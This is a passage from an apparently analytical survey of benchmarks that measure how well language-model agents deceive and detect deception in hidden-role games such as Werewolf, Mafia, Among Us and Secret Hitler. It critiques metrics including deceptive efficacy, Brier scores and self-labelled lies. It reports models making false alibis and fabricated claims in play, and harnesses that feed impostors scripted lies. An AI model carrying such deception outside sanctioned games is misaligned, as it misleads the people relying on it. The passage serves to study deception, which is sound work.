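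*Game Arena* gives a model its private reasoning from earlier turns, so Felix can look up why he claimed to have checked Greta. Without those notes, he would have to reconstruct his plan from his speeches. That would be a harder test of consistency but less like human play, because people remember having lied. Researchers who ask players extra questions during a game should keep the answers out of this record, as Bailis and colleagues did with their trial votes, because a player who has named a suspect in private may stick to that choice.

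### Names and invalid replies

Pseudonyms hide which model is playing, but they can also affect who wins. In Mini-Mafia, players called Bob won 55.96% of their games and players called Diana 53.76%, a difference of 2.2 points, with Alice and Charlie in between. That difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, although comparing the highest and lowest of four names makes a large gap more likely. Costa and Vicente also mention a mild gender bias, but the average win rates for male and female names differ by only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

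If one of two closely matched models always played as Bob, an advantage of 2.2 points could decide which ranked higher. Bailis and colleagues draw eight names at random from a list of 17 for each game and shuffle the candidates on each ballot. Eckhaus and colleagues gave their human players new names in every game so that nobody could recognise an opponent from the previous game.

When a model's reply is unreadable, the *Game Arena* harness retries and, if that fails, skips the turn. Mini-Mafia treats an unreadable speech as silence and replaces an unreadable vote with a random one. Random votes are a poor choice in a test of detection because the villager in Mini-Mafia casts the deciding vote between two suspects. A model that always got the format wrong would be right half the time, just like a model that can't tell who is lying. Skipping the vote avoids this problem, though it can turn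 a majority into a tie. Both methods are milder than the one in *Multicultural Spyfall*, which makes the whole side forfeit.

Some missed turns are not caused by the model. The server may be down, or *Game Arena*'s filter for violent or inappropriate language could catch an ordinary remark about the game's nightly killings. The log should record the reason for every missed turn, and the results should give the rate for each model and role.

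### One model per team or a mixture

Foaster, like Bailis and colleagues, assigns a single model to each side. This makes the match a simple contest between two models, and a tester can learn something useful about that pair from a hundred games. The weakness, as in Spyfall, is that style can reveal a player's side. Bailis and colleagues saw this with GPT-4, which wrote long, formal speeches, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was brief and sarcastic. Both models seemed good at noticing the difference and using it to work out who was on the other team.

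Two werewolves played by the same model can also expose each other. In another Foaster game, Grok 4 played both werewolves against a village of Qwen3 models. Whenever someone questioned one werewolf, the other rushed to defend it, and the two had voted together in the election for mayor. The villagers pointed out the pattern and removed one of them, and the witch poisoned the other that night. Two different models might not have coordinated so obviously.

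In a mixed match, each seat can have a different model, so style no longer reveals a player's side. *Game Arena* mixes models and estimates each one's contribution in each role from the whole set of games. This takes far more data, because a strong werewolf may lose because of a careless partner. Even with 31,472 games, the organisers could not reliably rank the 28 pairs of models as teammates, since nearly half of the possible comparisons between pairs never occurred.

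A tester with a small budget should therefore have one model play all the werewolves and another play all the villagers. As in Spyfall, some games should have one model in every seat to check whether style affects the results. If that model's werewolves escape much more often in these games than against the other model's villagers, those villagers may be recognising their style or may simply be better at detection. A few games with villagers from both models would help to tell these explanations apart.

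## Scoring how well an agent hides its role

A hidden player can win without deceiving anyone. *Lies We Can See*, the 3D version of Among Us, tested restricting the impostors (the game's hidden players) to a first-person view. The impostors killed nobody in ten games because they couldn't find their targets. One impostor team still won because time ran out, and scoring by win rate would count that game as successful concealment.

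Measures of concealment can also give conflicting results for the same game. Suppose the village votes out Greta, the real seer, with four votes to Felix's two, and the werewolves later win. Before anyone spoke that morning, each of the three plain villagers gave every other player a 40% chance of being a werewolf.

| Measure | Felix | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Survived the vote | Yes | Yes |
| Votes received | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
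| Plain villagers' average suspicion | Rose from 40% to 53% | Fell from 40% to 30% |
| False statements | Claimed to be the seer and to have checked Greta | None |
| Outside judge reading the transcript | Names him | Misses him |

Hugo scores at least as well as Felix on every row, even though Felix did the harder job. After the seer correctly accused him in public, Felix persuaded the village to remove her instead.

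### Asking the other players

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) introduces AmongUs-X, a benchmark that scores concealment through belief elicitation. In Among Us, crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while one or two impostors try to kill them unseen. When someone finds a body or presses the emergency button, the survivors meet and vote. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win by equalling the crew in number or lasting until time runs out.

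The benchmark covers 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games, of which 1,920 were self-play. At every meeting, the harness asks the players whom they suspect, once before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. Deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of impostor *i*:

Δ*S*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*b*ⱼ,before(*i*) − *b*ⱼ,after(*i*)).

Here *b*ⱼ(*i*) is the probability that crewmate *j* assigns to *i* being an impostor, and *n* is the number of crewmates asked. If three crewmates put this probability at 20%, 40% and 30% before the meeting and at 50%, 30% and 40% after it, Δ*S* is −0.10. A positive score means that crewmates suspected the impostor less, on average, after the meeting.

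No model had a positive average in self-play. The table shows six of the 21 models. The detection score is one minus the mean squared error of the crewmates' beliefs, so a higher score means more accurate beliefs.

| Model | Impostor wins | Deceptive efficacy | Detection by its own crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | −0.023 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.7% | −0.020 | 0.824 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 35.0% | −0.005 | 0.777 |
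| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.0% | −0.156 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.8% | −0.167 | 0.854 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% | −0.112 | 0.857 |

The number of impostors affected the results far more than the choice of model usually did. Impostors won 6.5% of self-play games with one impostor among five players, and 54.4% with two among six.

### What win-based ratings track

Mirakhor then had 20 of the models play against each other and rated each one separately as crewmate and as impostor, using the log-odds of its win rate in that role. Crewmate ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with detection, but impostor ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with deceptive efficacy and 0.47 with a survival score. Two more elaborate rating methods, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill, gave correlations of 0.19 and 0.17 with deceptive efficacy.

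The data support a weaker claim than Mirakhor's conclusion that win-based ratings miss impostor deception entirely. With only 20 models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.25 to 0.60, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The thesis reports a narrower interval (−0.10 to 0.42) because it was calculated by resampling meetings, which leaves out the uncertainty about which models happened to be tested.

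The self-play results point the other way. The thesis's correlation table gives 0.65 between impostor wins and deceptive efficacy, slightly above the 0.60 for survival, although Mirakhor calls the relation "essentially flat". The win rate is still a poor measure of concealment, because in self-play a model that is bad at detecting impostors makes it easier for its own impostors to win. Llama 3.2 3B has the highest impostor win rate of the 21 models and the least accurate crew, so its impostors probably win because the crew detects them poorly.

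The survival score has its own problem. It is the harmonic mean of two shares:

η = 2πσ / (π + σ),

where π is the number of kills divided by the number of crewmates at the start, and σ is the share of the game that the impostor survived. An impostor who kills two of four crewmates and lasts to the end scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. Killing crewmates and staying alive is how an impostor wins, so some correlation with the win rate is there by construction. It says little about why the impostor survived. One who waits out the clock without killing scores zero and still wins.

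### Why suspicion usually rises

Zero is too strict a threshold for separating successful deception from failed deception. If crewmates weigh evidence correctly, suspicion of a guilty player must rise on average as evidence comes in.

Take a crewmate who gives a certain player a 25% chance of being the impostor and asks where that player was. Suppose 60% of impostors stumble over the question, and so do 40% of innocent players. By Bayes' rule, suspicion rises to 33% after a stumble and falls to 18% after a smooth answer. An impostor stumbles 60% of the time, so the average afterwards is

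0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 18% ≈ 27%.

The impostor's expected Δ*S* is about −0.02, even though four in ten answers made the crewmate less suspicious. The average can be positive only if listeners misread the evidence. A slightly negative score against a careful crew may therefore be excellent play, and agents in AmongUs-X may have deceived others even though all the scores are negative.

The harness also makes lying harder. It checks players' claims about where they were against its movement log and can insert "LIE DETECTED" into a listener's prompt, exposing a contradiction that a human crewmate might have missed. But it helps impostors too. After each kill, the program picks a false alibi for them, and at each meeting it offers three ready-made lies: a safe alibi, an accusation against a crewmate, or a claim to have seen the victim alive elsewhere. A filter rejects speeches in which they give themselves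 away. Mirakhor added these aids because impostors otherwise confessed or named the murder scene. With the filter on, 54.6% of impostors' utterances contained a false alibi, compared with 17.8% without it. The scores therefore reflect how well a model delivers a lie it was offered while a program checks its story, rather than how well it can invent a lie and get away with it.

A third difficulty is that Δ*S* covers a whole meeting. If a witness saw the murder, suspicion will rise whatever the impostor says. To isolate the effect of a single message, a tester could copy the game just before the impostor speaks, replace the message in one copy with a neutral one such as "I have nothing to add", and compare the listeners' beliefs in the two copies. Felix would do well on this test, since he would probably have been voted out if he had said nothing after the seer's accusation. The test requires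 one extra set of questions per message.

All of this depends on the elicited beliefs being meaningful. Mirakhor reports that they are well calibrated, meaning that players judged 70% likely to be impostors are impostors about 70% of the time. But in the data behind that claim, only 2% to 6% of the players judged were impostors. A crewmate at a meeting has at most six others to judge, and at least one of them must be an impostor or the game would be over, so the figure should be at least 17%. Until someone explains the mismatch, the calibration result is hard to rely on. In self-play, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was also wider, at 5 to 11 percentage points per model.

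### Influence and votes

Deceptive efficacy measures what crewmates believe about one player. AmongUs-X also measures social influence, which is how much a meeting changes the way everyone else intends to vote. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the others' average voting intentions before and after the discussion. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of intentions have nothing in common.

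An impostor can get a high influence score because the crew turned against it. If everyone plans to skip the vote before the meeting and everyone plans to eject the impostor after it, the impostor's influence is 1, the maximum. The two Gemini models had the highest influence as impostors (about 0.42) and were among the worst for deceptive efficacy. Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two measures was −0.73. Mirakhor describes such models as persuasive in aggregate but not in their own defence, though a simpler reading is that the crew found them out. The formula also doesn't separate one speaker's persuasion from another's. It credits each speaker with the movement of the whole group, so everyone at a meeting gets nearly the same score. A signed version at least records whether votes moved towards the impostors or away from them.

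Counting the votes a hidden player receives takes less work and needs no private questions. Votes are also closer to what matters in the game, since suspicion that never becomes a vote does the player no harm. But the count depends on how well the group organises itself. AmongUs-X splits each meeting into testimony, cross-examination and final arguments. When Mirakhor removed those stages, the share of skipped votes rose from 37% to 47%, which would make any impostor look less suspicious. Groups can also vote for a poor reason, such as who spoke first. A raw count therefore needs to be compared with the votes that ordinary players receive in the same games. If werewolves and villagers attract equal shares, the werewolves are blending in, although perhaps only because the village votes at random. Vote dispersion, the Spyfall measure, has the further fault of giving the spy no credit for getting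 an innocent player blamed.

### An outside judge

Researchers can compare games with no players in common, including games played by humans, by having a judge read the transcripts and guess the roles. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) used such a judge in *Hidden in Plain Text* to test whether models deceive better than people do.

The researchers ran 35 games of Mafia with ten GPT-4o players, two of them mafia. The players chatted without taking turns, in a setup adapted from Eckhaus and colleagues' system. The comparison set was 28 existing games played by people recruited online, with 7 to 12 players each. GPT-4-Turbo then read each transcript up to the end of a given day, with the roles of eliminated players removed, and named two suspects.

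| Transcript up to | Model games: at least one mafia named | Human games: at least one mafia named |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 |
| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 |
| All transcripts | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Random guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |

The judge correctly named both mafia players in 8.1% of the model transcripts and 12.6% of the human ones. Kao and colleagues conclude that models blend in better and so deceive more effectively.

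The sample is too small to support that conclusion. The overall gap is 6.4 points, and the margin of error would be about 14 points even if all 198 transcripts were independent. They aren't, because each game appears once for every day it lasted. The gap also reverses on day 4, though the paper describes the result as consistent across days. Part of the gap comes from the human games having slightly fewer players, which makes guessing easier. The judge beat random guessing by 14.5 points on model games and 18.3 points on human ones, a difference of 3.8 points.

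Random guessing is also too weak a baseline after the first day. The mafia only kill bystanders, so a judge can rule out anyone who died at night. After two night kills, guessing among the remaining eight players finds at least one mafia member 46% of the time. Some of the judge's improvement from day to day could therefore come from ruling out the dead rather than from anything the mafia said. On day 1, before any night kills, its accuracy on model games was slightly below chance.

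Even if a larger study confirmed that model mafia are harder to identify, it wouldn't show that they deceive better, because the two sets of transcripts differ so much in length. The models wrote about 269 messages per game, averaging 110 words each, or roughly 30,000 words, while the people wrote about 430 words per game. Kao and colleagues reply that length can't have confused the judge, because the judge did better with more days to read. But that result compares longer and shorter stretches of the same kind of game, so it is weak evidence about transcripts that differ in length by a factor of nearly 70.

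A more basic objection is that how well a mafia member blends in depends on how the other players behave. All ten players in a model game are GPT-4o, so the bystanders write like the mafia. In one game the judge named Ronny, a bystander, partly because he had tried to turn suspicion onto others. If innocent players behave like that, a mafia member can hide among them without any special skill. The score also doesn't measure whether the mafia fooled the other players. A mafia member the judge misses may still have been voted out on the first day. A fairer comparison would put people and models in the same games, limit everyone to messages of similar length, and check how often the other players vote out human and model mafia members.

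Judges can also recognise a role for reasons unrelated to deceit. *Tells of a Lying Machine* analyses 150 games of Chinese Werewolf among 12 models, including Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. A text classifier distinguished the werewolf side from the village side with 85.7% accuracy. The same kind of classifier distinguished seers, witches, hunters and guards from plain villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although none of these players is a werewolf. A seer has inspections to report and a villager doesn't, so the subject matter alone can reveal the role.

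The researchers therefore compared only ordinary werewolves with ordinary villagers. Five models judged one speech at a time, after seeing two labelled examples of each role. Their accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a more believable estimate of how much one speech reveals about the speaker's role, and any study that uses a judge should restrict the roles similarly. The restriction doesn't remove every difference, since werewolves still know who their partners are.

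### Outright lies and vague answers

A transcript can also be scored statement by statement. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) measures how often Werewolf players make deceptive statements. This frequency doesn't show whether the deception worked, and it depends heavily on what counts as deception. Falsification is an outright lie, like Felix's claim to be the seer. Equivocation is misleading vagueness, like Dmitri's answer about visitors.

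In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, each with 4 to 8 players. Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, played every role, and Gemini labelled what the players said in meetings. Of the statements sorted by type of deception, 91.2% were equivocation, 2.2% were falsification and 0.7% were concealment in the narrow sense of leaving out a relevant fact. The rest could not be classified. None of the types predicted who won.

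The researchers suggest that safety training discourages plain falsehoods but not vagueness. The data fit another explanation just as well, which is that impostors had few chances to lie because they rarely asserted anything. In a separate analysis of the same games, 98% of all utterances were directives, such as a proposal to check a room together, and only 1.7% of impostors' utterances asserted a fact. The labelling scheme also has no category for an honest remark, so ordinary vague talk may well have been labelled as equivocation.

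We also don't know how well Gemini recognised lies. Its labels matched those of human coders on 86% of a test sample, which was higher than the coders' agreement with each other (73%). But the sample had only 50 utterances, so at a falsification rate of 2.2%, it would have contained about one falsification.

Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections (correlation 0.56), which they interpret as players becoming evasive under pressure. But every ejection requires a meeting, and every meeting adds several rounds of speech, so games with more ejections would contain more equivocation even if nobody changed how they spoke. Measuring equivocation per utterance would test their interpretation better.

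Agents built on other models and harnesses lie more boldly. *Lies We Can See* lists 23 kinds of deception, based on two authors' reading of 48 game logs, with separate labels for falsification, equivocation and concealment. The falsifications include invented alibis and false eyewitness reports. In the harness settings where impostors won more games, they tended either to tell more of these lies or to kill more carefully, for example by stalking a victim and fleeing the scene. Some successful models relied on fabrication, while others behaved like an ordinary crewmate.

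A count of false statements doesn't include that last strategy, because an impostor who stands at a control panel pretending to work deceives onlookers without speaking. This camouflage separated winning models from losing ones more clearly than anything they said. A score based only on speech may therefore miss the best hiding in a game played partly through movement.

A count of false statements can also include honest mistakes. Before Mirakhor added the speech filter to AmongUs-X, 26.3% of crewmates' utterances in meetings contained hallucinations, such as a reference to a room the speaker had never visited, even though crewmates had no reason to deceive anyone. The filter cut this to 7.8%. A player's private reasoning, if the harness saves it, can help separate lies from mistakes. A tester should also report how often ordinary players make false statements, to show how many to expect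 from error alone.

AmongUs-X scores an alibi by dividing the number of rooms that appear in both the player's claims and the game log by the number that appear in either. The score therefore can't distinguish leaving rooms out from lying about them. A crewmate who visited five rooms and truthfully mentions only one scores 0.2, the same as an impostor who visited three rooms and names one of them plus two false ones (one shared room out of five). Mirakhor also leaves open whether a high score is good for an impostor, since a true alibi can also mislead.

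### What marks a werewolf's speech

*Tells of a Lying Machine* describes how models talk when they hold the werewolf role. It doesn't call any speech a lie, because nobody checked whether the speeches were true. After adjusting for the model and the length of the speech, the researchers found that werewolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, and also more expressing uncertainty. Werewolves also sounded less aggressive.

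These differences are far too small to expose anyone. The certainty gap is 0.074 dictionary matches per 100 words, or about one extra match in 1,350 words, and the platform cuts off each speech at 240 characters.

The clearest word-count signal was that werewolves seemed to use more emotionally intense language, but nearly all of the effect came from one Chinese word, *tai* ("too"). *Tai* doesn't always express strong emotion. One werewolf, for example, used it to argue that a pair of inspection reports was "too much of a coincidence". A tester who counts words should check whether the result holds when the most frequent ones are removed one at a time.

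Three annotators who didn't know the roles found more differences than the dictionary analysis did. They rated 392 speeches from 0 to 3 on several traits. Werewolves scored 0.42 higher on overcompensation, meaning defences out of proportion to the accusation, which was the largest difference. They also scored higher on presenting themselves as trustworthy, talking about themselves and emotional emphasis. The choice of traits drew on earlier exploratory work with the same project's data, so testing them on a fresh set of games would be a useful check.

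When the researchers changed only the role prompt in a saved game, models used 0.164 more certainty words per 100 words as werewolves posing as villagers than as real villagers. So the role prompt can change a model's style even when the model is trying to sound ordinary. The comparison doesn't measure whether other players notice the change.

### Secret Hitler and newer models

The measures so far mostly cover a single meeting or speech. In Secret Hitler, a player has to stay hidden for longer. Most players are liberals, and a few are fascists who secretly coordinate around one player with the role of Hitler. Each round, the group elects a government that draws policy cards in private and enacts one. Because the draw is private, a fascist who enacts a fascist policy can always blame the cards.

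*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) compares language models with rule-based programs and human games. Of its three metrics, Role Identification Accuracy measures how well a player works out who is who, Deception Retention Rate measures how well a player keeps up a deception over the rounds, and Game State Impact Rate measures a player's effect on the state of the game. Models playing fascists consistently had negative impact scores, often revealed hidden information, and failed to sustain their deception. The models' games were about 40% shorter than human games.

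Game length is weak evidence unless we also know how the game ended. A game can end early because the liberals found and killed Hitler, or because they trusted him enough to elect him chancellor after three fascist policies had passed, which wins the game for the fascists. The retention rate is more relevant, because a disguise that lasts one round can produce the same result as one that lasts six.

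Prompting the models to reason step by step, or giving them a memory, did not help. Win rates in fascist roles were up to 23.2% worse with these aids. One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B (2024), agreed with expert human players on 59.7% of votes, while a rule-based program agreed on 86.7%. Bauer had completed a thesis version of the study by November 2025, so the results don't cover any model released in 2026. Bauer, Kaesberg and colleagues have since built *ParliamentBench* (2026) on the same framework and metrics, so later models can be compared directly with these.

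Whether newer models appear to hide better depends on the measure used. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested 18 models in *Among Us* and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at producing deception than at detecting it. Mirakhor used the same game and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that larger models are better at detecting deception but not at producing it. In self-play, the strongest commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro) averaged −0.096 for deceptive efficacy, and the cheaper ones averaged −0.082.

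The self-play comparison is unfair to strong models, because each had to fool a crew as capable as itself. Mirakhor found the same pattern among open-weight models when they played other models, which is better evidence. But only 74 of the 380 possible pairings were played, so the impostors did not all face the same crews. GPT-5.4, which had one of the least negative scores in self-play, was left out of those matches because of its cost. A direct test would have old and new models play the impostor against the same crew and compare how much suspicion each attracts.

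## Scoring how well an agent detects deception

Detecting deception in these games can mean spotting a false statement, identifying a hidden player, or voting for one. A model can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others, so a detection score is hard to interpret until the tester specifies which ones it covers.

### False statements, hidden players and votes

Suppose that on the first day Greta, the seer, says she is a plain villager so that the werewolves won't kill her that night. Jonas correctly suspects that she is lying, but he wrongly concludes that she is a werewolf and votes against her. Ines believes what everyone says, including Greta, but she decides that Felix is a werewolf because Hugo rushes to defend him whenever anyone questions him. When most players turn against Greta, Ines votes with them to avoid standing out.

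| | Spots Greta's false statement | Identifies a werewolf | Votes for a werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |

Models make Ines's mistake too. Costa and Vicente describe a game of Mini-Mafia in which Claude Sonnet 4 plays the villager who must choose between a detective and a mafioso. It says it is leaning towards believing the detective and that the mafioso sounds defensive. Then it votes against the detective, and the mafia wins.

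### Precision, recall, accuracy and the Brier score

Precision is the share of flagged statements that are lies. Recall is the share of lies that the detector flags. Accuracy is the share of all statements, true and false, that the detector judges correctly.

Precision and accuracy depend on the base rate, here the share of statements that are lies. For example, a detector that flags 60% of lies and 10% of honest statements will have different precision and accuracy on three sets of 100 statements if each set contains a different number of lies.

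| | 10 lies | 30 lies | 70 lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Lies missed | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| Honest statements flagged | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Honest statements passed | 81 | 63 | 27 |
| Precision | 40% | 72% | 93% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 81% | 69% |
| Accuracy of the best fixed answer | 90% ("honest") | 70% ("honest") | 70% ("lie") |

The detector is equally good in all three columns, yet its precision ranges from 40% to 93%. Its accuracy is highest in the column where lies are rare, but flagging nothing would have been even more accurate there. Flagging every statement gives a precision equal to the share of statements that are lies, so a precision of 72% is impressive if that share is 30% and nearly worthless if it is 70%.

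Votes need the same comparison, against what random voting would score.

The Brier score is for detectors that state probabilities. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p*ᵢ and the truth *o*ᵢ, which is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest statement:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. If an agent puts the chance that a speaker is lying at 80%, it adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum when the speaker is lying and 0.64 when the speaker is honest. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Always answering with the base rate *b* scores *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.21 when 30% of statements are lies and 0.09 when 10% are, so a low score may only mean that lies were rare. The detection score in AmongUs-X is one minus a Brier score. In a game with one impostor, a crewmate who knew nothing and gave each of four other players a 25% chance of being the impostor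 would still get 0.81.

### What WOLF's figures cover

*WOLF* (December 2025) is the best-known attempt to score detection statement by statement. Agarwal and colleagues report 100 games of Werewolf, each with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor, but don't name the models that played. After every statement, the speaker privately labels it as honest or deceptive. Every other living player judges it and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

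The labels distinguish four types of deception. Omission is withholding something relevant, as when a seer keeps quiet about an inspection. Distortion is exaggerating or reframing something true. Misdirection is drawing attention away from what matters. Fabrication is making something up, as in Felix's claim to have checked Greta.

The paper's abstract reports that Werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and that the other players detected deception with a precision of 71% to 73% and an accuracy of 52%. These figures can't all describe the same set of statements. If 31% of statements were deceptive, a player who always answered "honest" would be right 69% of the time. Any detector with a precision above 50% would exceed 69% accuracy, because more of its flags would be right than wrong.

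The 31% covers only the werewolves' turns, while precision and accuracy cover judgements of statements by all roles. The paper's reported counts for its detection scores show a very different base rate.

| | Speaker's label: deceptive | Speaker's label: honest |
|---|---|---|
| Observer judged it deceptive | 702 | 213 |
| Observer judged it honest | 526 | 270 |

Of these 1,711 judgements, 1,228 (72%) concern statements that the speaker had labelled deceptive. An observer who always answered "deceptive" would therefore have been right 72% of the time, compared with the models' published accuracy of 52%. The counts also give a precision of 77%, a recall of 57% and an accuracy of 57%, but the paper reports 72%, 48% and 52%.

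Observers flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. Their suspicion scores had Brier scores of 0.26 to 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%.

The 31% is also doubtful because the paper's counts are inconsistent. The breakdown by role, in which werewolves labelled 56 of 74 statements (76%) deceptive, covers 324 statements, while the abstract counts 7,320. At the paper's average of 32.4 statements per game, 324 statements would cover ten games, not 100. A third table, which sorts 710 statements by type, has 40% of them as deceptive. Until someone reconciles these counts, neither the 31% nor the 52% is safe to quote as a measure of how often models lie or how well they detect lies.

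Agarwal and colleagues' data also contradict their conclusion that omissions tend to go unnoticed while outright fabrications get caught. Observers flagged 57.5% of omissions, 51.4% of honest statements and 40.1% of fabrications, though there were only 28 fabrications.

The suspicion scores by role are more useful because they show Jonas's mistake on a larger scale. The doctor attracted the most suspicion (60.8%), followed by the seer (55.1%), the werewolves (53.3%) and the villagers (47.9%). Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the doctor and the seer having to withhold information, which looks like deceit. If players voted by these averages, they would remove their own doctor first. The paper also reports that suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% as games went on, while suspicion of the doctor stayed near 45%. That is hard to reconcile with the doctor's average of 60.8%,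 so the finding that players improve over time also needs checking.

### Can a speaker label its own lies?

There is a good reason to ask the speaker, who alone might know whether a wrong accusation was a lie or an honest mistake.

In *WOLF*, however, villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, nearly as many as the werewolves did, although villagers rarely have a reason to lie. They may have counted ordinary caution as omission. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) used the same game engine with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. Its werewolves labelled about 95% to 100% of their statements deceptive, and its villagers 0% to 7%, which is much more plausible. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it isn't clear which caused the change, but labels that vary this much are an unreliable standard for scoring detection.

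Wrong labels can make the detection score too low or too high. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, an observer who judges every statement correctly scores only 80%. But observers that run on the same model as the speaker may make the same mistakes about what counts as deceptive, and so match the wrong labels without detecting any deception.

Joshi calls self-reported honesty a weaker standard than a logged fact. A tester should score claims about roles, inspections and votes against the game's log, and use the speaker's own honesty labels only for claims the log can't settle. The tester can also compare the labels with the log on the checkable claims to see how often the labels are right.

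### Asking a copy of the player

Belief elicitation, which asks agents who holds which role, mostly avoids the labelling problem because the program records the roles. The remaining difficulty is keeping the questions from influencing play.

After each public message, *MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) copies every living player's conversation so far, adds a question to the copy, and records the answer. The original conversation contains neither the question nor the answer, so the questioning doesn't affect how the player plays. The questions cover each player's likely role and the model's confidence in it, a ranking from most to least suspicious, and who the model thinks suspects it. This requires several extra model calls per player per message.

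The researchers compared 120 games with questions and 120 without, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The mafia won 84 of the games with questions and 89 of those without. The difference could easily be chance, although the test was too small to rule out an effect of 15 percentage points. Their other check is more convincing. They searched 113,794 saved messages from the players' own conversations for traces of the questions and found none.

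### From belief to vote

Karpov and colleagues compared each vote with the private ranking of suspects that the same player had given just before it. In the main batch of 30 games, played in Russian by DeepSeek, the top suspect matched the vote in 176 of 204 cases (86%), against 23.5% for random choice. The private rankings are worth collecting because they matched most votes without influencing them. A copy of the model produced each ranking, and the voting model never saw it.

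It does not make them correct, as two further batches show.

| Batch | Games | Living mafia identified in round 2 | Role guesses right at 80–100% confidence | Votes matching the top suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Russian | 30 | 62.5% | 61.4% | 86% |
| DeepSeek, second batch | 10 | 65.4% | 57.7% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 30.1% | 49.0% | 99% |

GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, voted for its top suspect almost every time but identified the mafia far less often than DeepSeek did, so its bad votes came from wrong suspicions. In the second DeepSeek batch, the models often identified the mafia and then voted for someone other than their top suspect, although 47 votes is a small sample. A win rate would not show whether an agent suspected the wrong player or failed to vote for the player it suspected.

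The models were also far too confident. In the main batch, their guesses had an average confidence of 89.6% but were right only 61.4% of the time. In the opening round, however, they answered "unknown" to 91.6% of questions about roles.

The wording of a tester's question can affect whether a player's vote seems to match its beliefs. In one game, a player called Bailey ranked Gray as the most suspicious player, labelled Gray a villager with 75% confidence, and then voted for Gray. Bailey may have had no better suspect, but a tester who had asked only about roles would have thought the vote contradicted the belief. Gray's own vote is harder to explain, because Gray had correctly labelled Logan as mafia and thought Bailey was a villager, but still voted for Bailey.

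Single answers can also be unreliable. The researchers asked the same question five times at each of nine saved moments, and the top suspect differed in 42 of the 90 pairs of answers from the same moment. All the disagreement came from introductions and nights. The answers at two votes and one discussion never varied, but that is a small sample. Repeating each question a few times would show how consistent a model's answers are, and their average would be steadier than any single answer.

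*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the opposite result. In its nine-player Werewolf games, the models' actions agreed with beliefs computed by a separate program only about 21% of the time. The program updated the probability of each role after every event, and the models were free to disagree with it. The low agreement therefore shows that the models and the program reached different conclusions, but it doesn't show that the models ignored their own beliefs.

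When the players could see the tracker's estimates, the village side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39% over 200 matched pairs of games. Yet showing the estimates only to the werewolves helped the village more than showing them only to the village. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. A higher win rate after adding beliefs to the prompt therefore does not necessarily mean that the players detect deception better.

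### How an accusation changes suspicion

Most of the evidence in Werewolf comes from other players, so a good detector must consider who is speaking as well as what they say. Yang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (September 2026) with 40 open-weight model configurations of up to 120 billion parameters. They used 1,224 messages from recorded seven-player games, each voicing one player's suspicion of another. Each model took the seat of a surviving village-side player. It rated the accuser and the target from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a werewolf), then read the message and reported how far each rating moved.

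Before the message, models of all sizes rated werewolves as more suspicious than villagers. The gap was 0.8 points for models of up to 4 billion parameters and about 1.3 for those above 10 billion.

When a model trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept an accusation from a trusted player without considering that the player may be lying. The similar rises are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because an observer who trusts two accusers equally should react to them equally, unless something in the wording gives the werewolf away. The model's main error was its earlier decision to trust a werewolf.

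Accusations from players the model already distrusts make a better test. Werewolves mostly want villagers voted out, so an accusation from a probable werewolf should, if anything, make the target look more innocent.

| Change in suspicion when a distrusted werewolf accuses someone | Target | Accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Models up to 4 billion parameters | +0.30 | −0.56 |
| Models of 30 billion or more | −0.12 | +0.47 |

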